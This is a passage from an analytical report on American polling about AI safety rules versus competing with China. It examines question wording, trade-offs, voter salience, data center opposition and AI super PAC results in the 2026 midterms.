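Party affects how strongly people feel about each aim. An October 2026 poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research found Republicans more likely than Democrats to rate competition with countries like China as highly important. The Los Angeles Times reported that about three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. The gap is wider on local data centers. In Quinnipiac's September polling, 85% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans opposed an AI data center in their own community, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). The parties disagree about AI, but these differences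 would not place the majority who want independent safety standards in one party and the majority who want to keep pace with China in the other.

At least 16% of respondents must have wanted both to slow AI development and to compete with China. There may be no such overlap among those who wanted development to stop, since 30% chose "stop" and 69% cared about competing with China, which adds up to only 99%. Consistent with this, CBS said Americans don't want to stop AI because most think the country needs it to compete. If CBS is right, people who care about competing with China should be much more common among those who would slow development than among those who would stop it. CBS's explanation is an interpretation of separate totals for each question, which can't confirm that difference.

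### Why the overlap does not rank the two aims

Claims Journal remarked that it was unclear how Quinnipiac's respondents ranked competition with China against AI safety. If the overlap between the two views is as small as the poll's figures allow, then out of 100 respondents 55 want both, 31 want standards only and 14 want to compete only. If they had to choose, and those who want only one of the two voted for it, standards could win by 86 to 14 or lose by 69 to 31, depending on the 55 who want both. Standards would need at least 20 of those 55 to win.

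The 81% who put safety before innovation weren't ranking safety against competing with China. A respondent may connect innovation with new apps and China with missiles, and so may put safety above innovation but below competing with China. The Associated Press-NORC poll makes it less likely that the public as a whole thinks this way. It had people rate several government aims on the same scale, and about half called promoting innovation extremely or very important. Slightly fewer said so about competing with China. Since the public rates competing with China no higher than innovation, competing with China probably wouldn't do much better against safety than innovation did, although it might among Republicans.

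Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that about 80% rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, and that the same share rated protecting American workers that highly. If "slightly fewer" than half means 47% for competing with China, then people who rated only human control that highly outnumber people who rated only competition that highly by 33 percentage points. People who rated both aims that highly count in both totals, so they don't affect the difference.

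This evidence should be read cautiously for two reasons. Almost anyone would want human control, but an independent standard is one disputed way of getting it. Also, at least 27% of adults rated both aims as extremely or very important, but those ratings don't show what they would give up. Results vary when pollsters make people choose. The voters in Swartz favored stricter rules even at the risk of losing the lead to China, while *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) notes a Politico poll in which respondents were split on slowing down and perhaps falling behind.

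### Three explanations for holding both views

People who want standards and also want to compete with China may think the two goals are compatible, may feel torn between them, or may just be agreeing with whatever the pollster puts to them. A politician should treat these three groups differently, because the first has asked for a particular combination of policies, the second could move either way in a campaign, and the third has expressed no firm view.

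Survey researchers call the habit of agreeing acquiescence. It is most likely when a question offers one proposal to support or oppose, or one aim to call important, and when the respondent is talking to a person. Quinnipiac's live interviewers called randomly generated landline and cell phone numbers in May 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), and very likely did the same in September. Random dialing gives Quinnipiac a probability sample, which is a strength, but respondents may feel awkward telling a stranger on the phone that they oppose safety standards.

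Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements, cannot explain most of the support for safety. Gallup asked respondents to choose between two proposals, each with a stated drawback, and 80% chose the rules. Quinnipiac's question on pace also had respondents choose, from four options, rather than agree with a statement. Respondents to the Associated Press-NORC poll also distinguished between aims, with a gap of more than 30 points between human control and competition with China.

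The China figures are more exposed to respondents who agree with whatever they are asked, since Quinnipiac and Gallup both asked whether a single aim was important. Even so, such respondents could account for the entire minimum overlap of 55% only if they made up at least 55% of the sample. If they make up *y* percent, at least 55 − *y* percent of the sample still hold both views sincerely. With 20% of such respondents, that leaves at least 35%.

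A pollster can measure the habit of agreeing by reversing the statement for half the sample. A random half is asked whether they agree that companies should have to meet independent standards, and the other half whether they agree that companies should be free to develop AI without them. Suppose 86% of the first half agreed and 30% of the second half did. Those figures add up to 116%, so at least 16% of the public would agree with both a statement and its opposite. A matching pair of statements on China would show whether the 69% depends more on this habit than the 86% does, as the wording suggests it may.

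The CBS results most clearly illustrate how the two aims could be compatible. A country can develop AI more slowly than it does today and still develop it faster than China, if China is slow enough or also slows down. Quinnipiac's wording is consistent with this, because Quinnipiac warned respondents that standards might slow AI development but did not tell them that China would gain.

The same fear could also explain both answers. Quinnipiac found that 52% of respondents worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 87% thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within two decades (Vigers and Lall, *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*). Someone with those worries might want safety tests so that criminals can't get a dangerous tool from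 an American company, and a strong American position so that a hostile government can't exploit a better tool. Quinnipiac also found widespread distrust of the people who run AI companies, which would be another reason to want the country ahead and its companies under supervision.

Only 12% of Gallup's respondents said the United States was moving ahead of other countries in AI development, while 34% said it was keeping pace and 22% said it was falling behind. Since 80% supported the safety rules, the great majority of supporters did not say the country was moving ahead, so few can have thought the rules compatible with keeping pace for that reason. They may have expected the rules to slow development only a little, or may not have considered how the rules would affect the country's position relative to others.

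That last possibility is close to ambivalence, in which a person wants both things and has not decided what to do when they conflict. Gallup's questions about weapons show how much opinion can shift when a question mentions rival countries. When Gallup asked only about American development of autonomous weapons that use AI, 39% of respondents supported it and 48% opposed it. If other countries developed such weapons first, 53% supported American development and 32% opposed it.

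The 14-point change in support might come from people who were torn and were swayed by the mention of a rival. It might equally come from people with a settled view that the United States should not build these weapons first but should build them if a rival does. Either group would change the totals in the same way. The result does suggest that some support for safety standards could depend on what people assume China will do. However, the case for matching a rival is unusually strong for weapons, because a safety test offers little defense against an enemy's weapon.

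To separate settled views from mixed feelings, researchers need to interview the same people more than once. People with a settled rule for choosing between safety standards and the lead over China should give the same pair of answers a month later, while people who are torn will often give a different pair. Survey totals can hide these changes, because if 15% of the public switch from standards to the lead and another 15% switch the other way, the totals stay the same and the public looks far more decided than it is.

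The pollster could also ask everyone who holds both views how much, if at all, independent standards would help China catch up. People who answer "not at all" see no conflict, even if they are wrong about the industry. The pollster would learn more from those who expect a real loss. If they still choose standards, and do so again in the second interview, they have accepted that loss. If they hesitate, pick "not sure" or change sides when the interviewer reverses the order of the options, counting them in a majority for standards or for keeping pace with China would overstate how settled their views are.

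## What voters choose when falling behind China is the price

When American pollsters ask people to weigh caution about AI against competition with China, caution usually wins, by margins that have ranged from 10 to 61 points. Much of that range comes from differences in the questions. The margin is largest when the pollster doesn't mention the possible downsides of caution, and smallest when respondents hear that strict rules might let China take the lead.

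### Large majorities for being careful

In December 2025, Fox News (2025) asked 1,001 registered voters what the top priority of American AI policy should be. Eighty percent chose "careful development to address potential risks and effects within the United States", and 19% chose "rapid advancement to maintain a global lead ahead of China and other nations". A Democratic firm and a Republican firm ran the poll together and drew names at random from a national voter file. Live interviewers telephoned about three quarters of the respondents. The pollsters also varied the order of the two options so that the order wouldn't favor either one.

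The wording is weaker than the sample, because the careful option includes no downside. A voter who thinks the United States can be careful and still lead could choose it without accepting any loss. Hardly anyone wants a powerful technology to be developed carelessly, and "careful" could also describe either a few weeks of testing or a two-year pause.

The AI Policy Institute got a similar result when it polled 1,040 Americans in late June 2024. According to TIME, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to make the United States the first country with extremely powerful AI. The institute described the careful approach as one that would stop the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against Americans, so a voter who mainly feared China could have chosen caution for that reason.

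Responses were less lopsided when the institute asked the same people how the United States should use its advantage in AI. Half wanted the country to enforce safety restrictions and aggressive testing so that nobody could build a dangerously powerful system. Another 23% wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible and gain a decisive advantage over China, and the remaining 27% chose neither. Both options were ways to use an existing US lead, so the result is weak evidence of whether voters would give that lead up.

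The press release for a more recent poll describes the choice voters made in two different ways. Stagwell, a marketing company that runs the monthly poll with a Harvard research center, published the results on 30 September 2026. Its *September Harvard Caps / Harris Poll* (2026) put support for a bipartisan agency to regulate AI at 74% and reported that 66% favored such an agency over competition with China. The headline, however, describes two thirds of voters as putting the safe use of AI ahead of that competition, and a voter can want AI used safely without wanting a new federal agency. Neither description mentions how much ground the country might lose.

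### Closer results when losing the lead is a stated risk

Change Research posed the trade-off more directly when it asked 2,702 registered voters, from 3 to 7 April 2026, to weigh stricter AI rules against the possibility that the United States would give up its lead to China. Swartz reports that a majority chose the stricter rules, but the text of the article does not give the percentage. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats or independents were, but more Republicans favored the rules than opposed them, even with China in the question.

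That last phrase is weaker than Swartz's account of an earlier Change Research survey. In March 2025 the firm asked 2,299 registered voters about strict rules without presenting falling behind China as the trade-off, and majorities in every party favored them. If Republican support has since slipped from a majority to a plurality, the mention of China is one possible cause. Another is that Trump, Cruz and Sacks spent much of the intervening year arguing against regulation.

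Scott Rasmussen found a more divided public a month before the April survey. In an online poll for Napolitan News Service (2026), he asked 1,000 registered voters whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI under limited government regulation or imposing strict regulation that might let a country such as China become the world leader. Limited regulation was the bigger risk for 43%, strict regulation for 33%, and 23% were not sure. Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to see limited regulation as the bigger risk, by 48% to 42%. Change Research's survey found the reverse party pattern, but each party had only a few hundred respondents, so the six-point gap could easily be chance.

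Rasmussen's question described the risks of strict rules but not those of weak ones. In 2024, the AI Policy Institute described the attacks that caution would prevent and mentioned no danger from moving slowly. Each wording favors one side, so public opinion probably lies between the institute's 75% and Rasmussen's 43%. The split in the Politico poll that Goddard cites is closer to Rasmussen's result.

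### The same voters before and after they heard about China

A conservative polling project, America's New Majority Project, went further and tried to change people's minds. For its *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024), the polling firm McLaughlin & Associates surveyed 2,000 registered voters online from 11 to 14 May 2024, in partnership with Gingrich360, the company of former Republican House Speaker Newt Gingrich.

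The pollsters first asked whether voters preferred policies that "allow Americans to develop AI technology as quickly as possible" or policies that limit its development. Voters preferred limits by 66% to 19%. The pollsters then told the same voters that slowing down could make China and its Communist Party the world leader in AI, and asked which was the greater risk to Americans' safety. Of these voters, 43% chose Chinese leadership in AI and 36% chose rapid development at home. The survey also found that 74% had no trust in the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement to limit AI.

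Finally, the pollsters repeated the survey's opening question. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible had risen to 33% and support for limits had fallen to 50%, reducing the lead for limits from 47 points to 17.

The project's slides describe this as 14% of Americans changing their opinion, which is too low because 14 points is only the net gain for speed. Support for limits fell 16 points, so at least 16% of the sample stopped supporting them, some switching to "don't know". If other voters moved toward limits, the number who changed their answers is higher still.

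The survey had no control group of randomly chosen voters who answered the opening question twice without hearing about China in between. Some people may have guessed that the pollster expected a new answer, especially as the repeated question began with the word "now", which would exaggerate the effect of hearing about China. Others may have stuck to their first answer to seem consistent, which would hide some of that effect. The published figures don't show how much each of these influenced the results.

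Still, limits led even though respondents heard about the Chinese threat twice and heard nothing about the possible harms of rapid development. America's New Majority Project concluded that the threat of Chinese leadership can soften support for restrictions, but that rapid development remains a minority position. Given Gingrich's politics, the sponsor had little reason to understate the appeal of rapid development.

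The totals also show that many voters were willing to accept limits on American companies alone. Since 74% did not trust China's rulers to keep an agreement and 50% still wanted limits at the end, at least 24% of the sample held both views. These people could hardly have been counting on a treaty to slow China down too.

Voters who fear Chinese leadership in AI do not necessarily want faster development. 43% called Chinese leadership the greater danger, seven points more than said the same of rapid development. Yet only 33% went on to choose speed, so at least 10% of the sample feared Chinese leadership more and still did not want AI developed as quickly as possible. Asking which risk is greater, as Rasmussen did, may therefore understate support for rules. More of Rasmussen's respondents might have backed strict regulation if they had been asked which policy they wanted.

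### How the wording tilts the result

Surveys that offer a "not sure" option give lower percentages for both sides, which makes them hard to compare with surveys that don't. The last column of the table corrects for this by counting only the people who picked a side. If 43% choose caution and 33% choose the alternative, for example, caution has 43 out of 76, or 57%. The table includes three questions where the downside of caution is slower innovation or progress, and one with no stated downside or rival, for comparison.

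| Survey | Cautious option | Price attached to it | "Not sure" allowed? | Result | Caution's share of those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 | Careful development | None stated; the other option is a lead over China | Only if volunteered | 80–19 | 81% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | Careful, controlled approach | None stated; the other option is to be first | Not reported | 75% in each party | – |
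| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | Use the US advantage to restrict everyone | No decisive advantage over China | 27% chose neither | 50–23 | 68% |
| Stagwell, September 2026 | An AI regulator, or safe use | Less weight on competition with China | Not reported | 66% for caution | – |
| Swartz, April 2026 | Stricter rules | Possible loss of the lead to China | Not reported | Majority for caution | – |
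| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | Strict government regulation | Possible Chinese leadership | Yes | 43–33 | 57% |
| America's New Majority Project, May 2024, first asking | Limits on development | None | Yes | 66–19 | 78% |
| America's New Majority Project, May 2024, second asking | Limits on development | Possible Chinese leadership, raised just before | Yes | 50–33 | 60% |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Protecting public interests | Slower innovation | Only if volunteered | 80–19 | 81% |
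| Change Research, March 2025 | Strict rules for safety and fairness | Slower innovation | 18% chose neither | 62–20 | 76% |
| Demand Progress, September 2025 | More government oversight | Slower AI progress | Yes | 57–24 | 70% |

Among people who picked a side, 57% to 60% choose caution when they have heard that China might take the lead, compared with 70% to 81% when the tradeoff is slower innovation. China may not explain the whole difference, because "strict government regulation" is a harsher phrase than "protecting public interests". But the options stayed the same in the New Majority survey, so their wording can't explain the drop there from 78% to 60%.

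The results also depend on whether a poll offers "not sure" as an answer. Only 1% of Fox News' respondents in December gave no answer, compared with 15% to 23% in the surveys marked "Yes" in the table. Suppose that 20 of every 100 people in the Fox sample had no real opinion and chose "careful" because it sounded safe. If they had been offered "not sure" and chosen it, the result would have been 60% for careful development and 19% for speed. Careful development would still lead by about three to one, but a fifth of voters would be undecided and easier for a campaign to win over.

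The pollsters who mentioned losing the lead all described it as a possibility, which is easier to accept than a certain loss. A voter who thinks losing the lead would be three times as bad as safety standards would be good should accept the standards only if the chance of losing the lead because of them is below one in three. When pollsters say only that China "might" lead, the voter has to guess that probability. If this voter guesses one in ten, they will choose the standards, but they would reject them if the loss were certain.

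These surveys measure both how much voters value the lead over China and how likely they think the country is to lose it. Analysts can't separate the two using the published totals. Presumably fewer voters would accept a certain loss than a possible one, but none of these results shows how many would accept a certain one.

### When the price is slower innovation

In the May 2026 Fox News poll, 80% said AI regulation should put "protecting public interests, even if it slows innovation" first, while 19% chose "promoting innovation, even if it increases risks to the public" (Fox News, 2026). Interviewers pressed anyone who answered "both" to pick one. The split was the same in December, when the rival option was a lead over China.

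The same share of voters chose caution whether the alternative was innovation or beating China, but the age pattern reversed. The matching totals therefore don't show that voters care equally about the two. In May, when the alternative was innovation, Fox News reported that 66% of voters under 30 put the public interest first, compared with 88% of those aged 65 and over. In December, when the alternative was beating China, Fox News found voters under 30 more likely than those over 65 to favor careful development.

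The New Majority survey also supports this. Before China came up, 73% of baby boomers and older voters wanted limits, compared with 55% of Generation Z. Afterward, support fell to 52% among the older group but barely changed among Generation Z, at 53%. The youngest voters were also less afraid of China to begin with. Of them, 23% called Chinese leadership the greater risk, compared with 49% of the oldest group. Voters under 30 made up only about 300 of the 2,000 respondents, so their figures have a margin of error of nearly 6 points. The 21-point fall among the oldest voters is much too large to be chance. If the pattern holds, warnings about China weaken support for AI rules most among the oldest voters, who otherwise support them most.

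Party made much less difference in that survey. Support for speed rose from 19% to 35% among Republicans and from 24% to 36% among Democrats. But Republicans value the lead more than other voters do when a pollster asks about it alone. According to Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* (2025), 80% of Republicans thought trying to preserve the American lead over China was worthwhile, compared with 61% of independents and 53% of Democrats.

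The same Change Research survey found 62% in favor of "strict rules to make AI safe and fair, even if it slows innovation". Only 20% preferred fewer rules to promote innovation and competitiveness, even at greater risk. Swartz later described the March 2025 result as support for stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive globally. Unless the survey included a separate question about global competitiveness, that description implies a greater sacrifice than voters had accepted, because a company can innovate more slowly than it would like and still beat its foreign rivals.

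Support was lower again in a survey that the Bullfinch Group conducted in September 2025. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) shows 57% of its 1,700 registered voters choosing more government oversight even if AI progress slowed, and 24% choosing faster progress even with less oversight. But 79% of the same voters said that companies should have to prove their systems safe before releasing them. That question mentioned neither a delay nor the government. Some voters may want proof of safety but not want officials to supervise it, so the 22-point gap can't all be attributed to the "even if" clause.

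Voters strongly favor safety when the question doesn't mention falling behind China. *Trump and AI*, an online survey of 1,007 likely voters from 15 and 16 September 2026, asked whether they prioritized safety or innovation in AI. It found that 76% chose safety, 12% chose innovation and 11% were not sure. Republicans also favored safety, by 73% to 18%.

### Sponsors, and the side of the argument that China is on

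Many of these surveys come from organizations that want a particular policy. Demand Progress is an advocacy group, and the AI Policy Institute campaigns for caution. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organizations whose members fear losing work to AI, commissioned another survey in early 2026. Jones (2026) reported in the Semafor article *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* that guardrails and copyright protection were both more popular than American leadership over China in technology. This finding compares levels of support for separate aims, so a respondent could endorse all of them without choosing.

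A sponsor can influence a poll's results by choosing the questions, their order and which answers to publicize, but the sponsor's politics explain less than one might expect. In the spring and early summer of 2024, the AI Policy Institute and Gingrich's pollsters each found 50% on the cautious side of a question involving China. The match is partly luck, since the two questions were different, but the institute's own results varied far more from one question to another. Among the same 1,040 people, 75% favored a careful approach and 50% favored using the American advantage to impose restrictions.

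Sponsors also decide whether China appears as a reason for or against rules. In another poll, from January 2025, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI, 2025) asked 1,228 people about mandatory cybersecurity requirements for AI companies. It told them that supporters wanted to protect vital systems from adversaries like China, and that opponents saw the requirements as a burden that would deter innovation. Respondents favored the requirements by 64% to 15%, with almost identical figures in both parties. Mentioning China probably helped the case for regulation here, because the rules would make it harder for a foreign government to steal American models.

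The institute also asked the same people how they would keep the American lead. Export controls and security requirements to hold China back were preferred by 45%, while 25% preferred subsidies and lighter regulation to speed America up. The other 30% were not sure, a larger share than on most of the survey's other questions. Republicans preferred the restrictions by 45% to 27%. A voter could easily want security requirements without wanting tests of whether a model is dangerous. But the answers suggest that many people who want to stay ahead of China do not see lighter regulation as the way to do it.

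## How much each goal matters to voters and whether it moves votes

Forced choices show which way voters lean, but a member of Congress also wants to know how many would change their vote. In a district of 100 voters, 80 might favor independent safety standards and 20 might oppose them. If only 2 of the 80 would choose a candidate based on this issue, but 5 of the 20 would, a candidate who sides with the majority gains 2 votes and loses 5. Candidates therefore have to consider both the size of the majority and the issue's salience, meaning how much it matters to voters compared with other issues.

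### The same opinion under two headlines

Two surveys seem to conflict on how much Americans want their country to lead in AI. In RAND's survey from spring 2025, 72% rated the importance of American leadership at least 6 out of 10. RAND's researchers answered "a resounding yes" to the question of whether the public sees AI as a competition the country must win. A year later, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reported that 43% of 3,488 adults surveyed from 22 to 28 June called it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. Another 34% called it somewhat important, and 22% called it not too important or not at all important.

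Much of the difference comes from the cutoff each organization chose. RAND published the full distribution of answers, so anyone can apply a different cutoff.

| Survey | Who counts as wanting to lead | Share | What a headline could report |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2025 | 6 or higher | 72% | A large majority wants to lead |
| RAND, 2025 | 8 or higher | 56% | A modest majority wants to lead |
| RAND, 2025 | 9 or 10 | 44% | Most people don't feel strongly about it |
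| RAND, 2025 | 10 only | 37% | Just over a third call it critical |
| Pew Research Center, 2026 | At least "somewhat" important | 77% | More than three quarters want to lead |
| Pew Research Center, 2026 | "Extremely" or "very" important | 43% | Fewer than half think it matters a lot |

RAND's figure falls from 72% to within about a point of Pew's 43% if we count only 9s and 10s, and Pew's figure rises above 72% if we include its "somewhat" group. So opinion may not have changed between the two surveys.

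RAND's headline called American leadership "crucial", which is too strong for its 72%. That figure includes everyone who chose 6 or higher on a scale where 6 is one step above the middle and 10 meant "critical to U.S. national interest". Even the 37% who chose 10 may include some people without strong feelings. Only 7% chose 9, which suggests that many respondents who liked the idea simply chose the highest score. A fair summary of both surveys is that about three quarters of Americans want their country to lead and about four in ten want it strongly.

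### Who wants to lead most

In the Pew survey, 54% of Republicans and people who lean Republican said leading was extremely or very important, compared with 34% on the Democratic side. The gap by age was wider, with 56% of people aged 65 and over saying so, 51% of those aged 50 to 64, 37% of those aged 30 to 49, and 26% of those under 30. More of the youngest group (36%) said leading mattered little or not at all. Leading was extremely or very important to 50% of men and 36% of women, and to 50% of people with a bachelor's degree and 39% of those without one. RAND had found the same patterns by sex and age, and lower ratings among people who had not studied beyond high school.

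Older Americans vote at higher rates than younger ones, especially in midterm elections, so the wish to lead in AI, which is stronger among older people, probably affects elections more than surveys of all adults suggest. In the New Majority survey of 2024, warnings about China likewise moved the oldest voters most and the youngest hardly at all. Young people's indifference to the race with China doesn't make them reliable supporters of regulation. The Los Angeles Times noted that they worry more than older people about the speed of AI development, but in the Fox News poll of May 2026 they were less willing than older voters to put the public interest ahead of innovation.

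Pew also asked which country is more advanced in developing AI, and 36% said China, 12% said the United States, 18% said the two were about equal, and 33% weren't sure. A politician who promises to protect America's lead is therefore referring to a lead that few people believe exists.

Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think China is ahead (43% to 30%), and women more likely than men (41% to 31%), yet Democrats and women cared less about leading. These group averages don't show how the two views are related among individuals. A Democrat who thinks China is ahead may well care more about leading than a Democrat who doesn't. Pew could check this by cross-tabulating the two questions.

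### Competition with China next to other aims

In the Associated Press-NORC poll that Labow described, slightly under half of adults rated competition with China highly, while about 80% did so for human control of AI. The figure for competition is close to Pew's 43% for leading in AI, though the two pollsters used different wording.

Competing with China also came last among the six aims that the Los Angeles Times listed from the poll, behind protecting workers, limiting environmental harm, growing the economy, promoting innovation and maintaining human control. The administration expects economic growth to be one benefit of winning the race, so some people who rated the economy highly and China lower may care more about that benefit than about beating China.

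Voters also felt fairly strongly about regulation. In a May Fox News poll, 40% of registered voters said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% said it was very urgent. The Human Artistry Campaign, whose survey also found guardrails more popular than beating China, called the subject "a vote-moving issue", according to Jones. Even strong, widespread support can't establish that the issue moves votes, because voters can act on an issue only if the candidates differ on it.

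Candidates have good reason not to differ on guardrails. In early 2026 the AI Policy Institute surveyed 3,969 likely voters in eight states with competitive Senate races and 2,830 in ten closely fought House districts (*New Polling*, 2026). In both groups 81% preferred guardrails, while 6% in the states and 8% in the districts preferred no regulation. Almost any candidate will therefore promise some kind of guardrails, and a voter who wants independent testing may find no candidate who openly opposes it.

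### Where AI ranked in the midterms

In an April 2026 survey of senior congressional staff, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), only 6% expected AI or data centers to be among voters' three most important issues in that year's elections, while 93% expected inflation and the cost of living to be. In NBC News' exit poll for the 3 November elections, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

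The staff were not as wrong as that comparison suggests. AI's apparent importance depended heavily on how many issues a voter could name.

| Survey | What voters answered | AI's result | Leading issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, July | The one issue they most wanted candidates to discuss, in their own words | Not among the six main categories | Economy, 29% |
| Pew, October | Whether each of 16 issues was very important to their vote | 44%, in 11th place | Economy, 84% |
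| Gallup, October | How important each of 11 issues was | 10th place | Economy and healthcare, each "extremely important" to 50% |
| New York Times/Siena, October | The most important issue in their vote for Congress | Under 1%, including data centers | Not reported |
| NBC exit poll, November | Whether AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor | 56% | Cost of living and corruption, about 90% each in CBS's report |

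The July figures come from Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 midterms approach economy is front and center* (2026) and the October ones from its *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026). Saad (2026) described Gallup's survey in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, and the 50% figures come from UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections*. AI's rankings in the Gallup and New York Times/Siena surveys come from the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI and the Likely* (2026). The 90% figure comes from CBS News (2026). NBC and CBS have long shared an exit poll, so their reports probably describe the same interviews.

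The figures of under 1% and 56% can both be right, because a voter may think AI matters a good deal and still care more about grocery prices, the war with Iran and corruption. Emerson's September survey, taken before the election, rated AI higher, with AI regulation among the most important factors, according to NDTV's *US Midterms*. CNN's exit poll almost certainly didn't include AI as an option, so its absence from the top issues isn't evidence that voters ranked it low. The six issues listed in The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026), from the economy at 39% to crime at 3%, add up to exactly 100%.

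Republicans care more than Democrats about leading in AI, but AI matters less to their votes. In Pew's October survey, 54% of people backing Democratic candidates said AI was very important to their vote, compared with 34% of people backing Republicans. Part of this gap arises because Democrats attached more importance than Republicans to most issues in 2026, as Saad found. The parties differ less in how they rank AI against other issues, with Democratic voters placing it 9th and Republican voters 12th.

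A rough calculation suggests which goal matters to voters who care about AI. If 44% treat AI as very important to their vote and about 80% rate human control highly, at least 24% do both. For competition with China, the two shares add up to less than 100%, so the overlap could be anywhere from zero to 44%. The calculation treats Pew's registered voters and the Associated Press-NORC poll's adults as one public, and human control is a broader goal than independent standards.

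These results make Hall's claim in May that Americans outside the technology world don't care about AI yet partly out of date. He is still right that very few rank it as their top issue. He also compared AI to social media, which people dislike but do nothing about. That comparison looks weaker after an election in which dozens of communities voted to restrict data centers.

### Anger about data centers is a different issue

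The exit poll asked about AI and data centers together, so nobody can tell how many of the 56% were thinking of safety. Some had a local data center in mind. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 76% of voters in the NBC poll would oppose a new data center in their community. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager who now runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told them that the centers represent fears about job losses and energy prices. He also associated the centers with corruption by "Big Tech oligarchs".

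Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on restricting data centers, 21 of them in Ohio, and sided against the industry on all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* cautions that trackers count these measures differently, and that they ranged from outright bans to advisory votes. None of them was about testing AI models. Blocking a data center does not make any model safer to release, and auditing a chatbot's ability to help make a biological weapon does not help a voter who wants lower electricity bills.

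The votes are still some evidence of how much people care about the race with China, because data centers are one of the few ways the race burdens ordinary people. The Action Plan describes building them as essential to winning. If most voters cared intensely about the lead, more of them might have accepted a data center nearby, though they may want the country to build data centers elsewhere.

Opposition to data centers also changed fewer votes than the lopsided local results suggest, at least among Republicans. Pew found that 61% of registered voters disliked political leaders who support building data centers near them, while 8% liked such leaders. Among Republican voters, 44% disliked them and 42% didn't mind either way. After the election, CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that most people who opposed a local data center voted for Democrats.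 Most self-identified Republicans also opposed one, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

### Which party voters trust

Democrats spent more than $100 million on advertisements portraying Republicans as too accommodating to AI companies, according to *AI fears, profits play yin-yang roles in CA* (Walters, 2026). Shortly before the election, it wasn't clear that voters trusted Democrats more than Republicans on AI. The Los Angeles Times reported that in the Associated Press-NORC poll, about 4 in 10 adults trusted neither party on AI, nearly 2 in 10 trusted both equally, and the rest were divided between the two. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better on AI. Sixty-seven percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

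An exit poll by Hart Research gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among voters in battleground areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). The sponsor, Climate Power, campaigns on data centers, so it has an interest in showing that the issue wins elections. The result is also narrower than AI as a whole, since voters could prefer Democrats on data centers while trusting neither party to regulate frontier models.

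### How the candidates fared

PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reported that Democrats who took hard lines on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia after long periods of Republican control. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott had once wanted the state to be the center of AI development, but during the campaign he promised to stop issuing permits for data centers. He still lost to Gina Hinojosa, who said the pause existed "in name only". Voters may not have believed him, or they may have been voting on other issues and given little weight to his position on data centers.

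The clearest sign that data centers hurt Republicans came from the party's own Senate campaign committee, which had warned that the centers were an "anchor" around the neck of Jon Husted. Husted, an Ohio senator who had backed tax breaks for data centers, went on to lose to Sherrod Brown. Nazzaro and Frazin also quoted environmental campaigners who credited the issue with Brown's victory, but the campaigners had more reason than the Republican committee to say so.

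Two networks of super PACs fought more directly over AI regulation. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, whose donors include the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants light federal rules that override state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won.

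Those success rates, 59% and 85%, are a poor guide to what voters wanted. Leading the Future put most of its general-election money into safe seats, where its candidates would have won without it. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to a WIRED analysis summarized in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. Among candidates in competitive races, it spent the most on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline" during the race.

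Fortune's tally of the closest races is a better test. Most Republicans backed by either network lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). If support for AI safety had won many votes by itself, the Republicans backed by Public First should have won more often than the others. The test is still rough because there were few such candidates, the networks did not choose them at random, and many voters probably never learned where either candidate stood on AI safety.

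The networks' most expensive race was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent over $8 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but Stan points out that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Voters who wanted stricter rules could have chosen either man.

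Even the candidates whom Leading the Future supported often avoided its message. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails", and Byron Donalds supported state AI regulation after the network had spent more than $2 million on advertisements for his campaign for governor of Florida, NDTV Profit reported. Politicians can respond to public opinion before anyone loses a seat over it, because they don't want to risk losing their own.

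### Rival readings of the result

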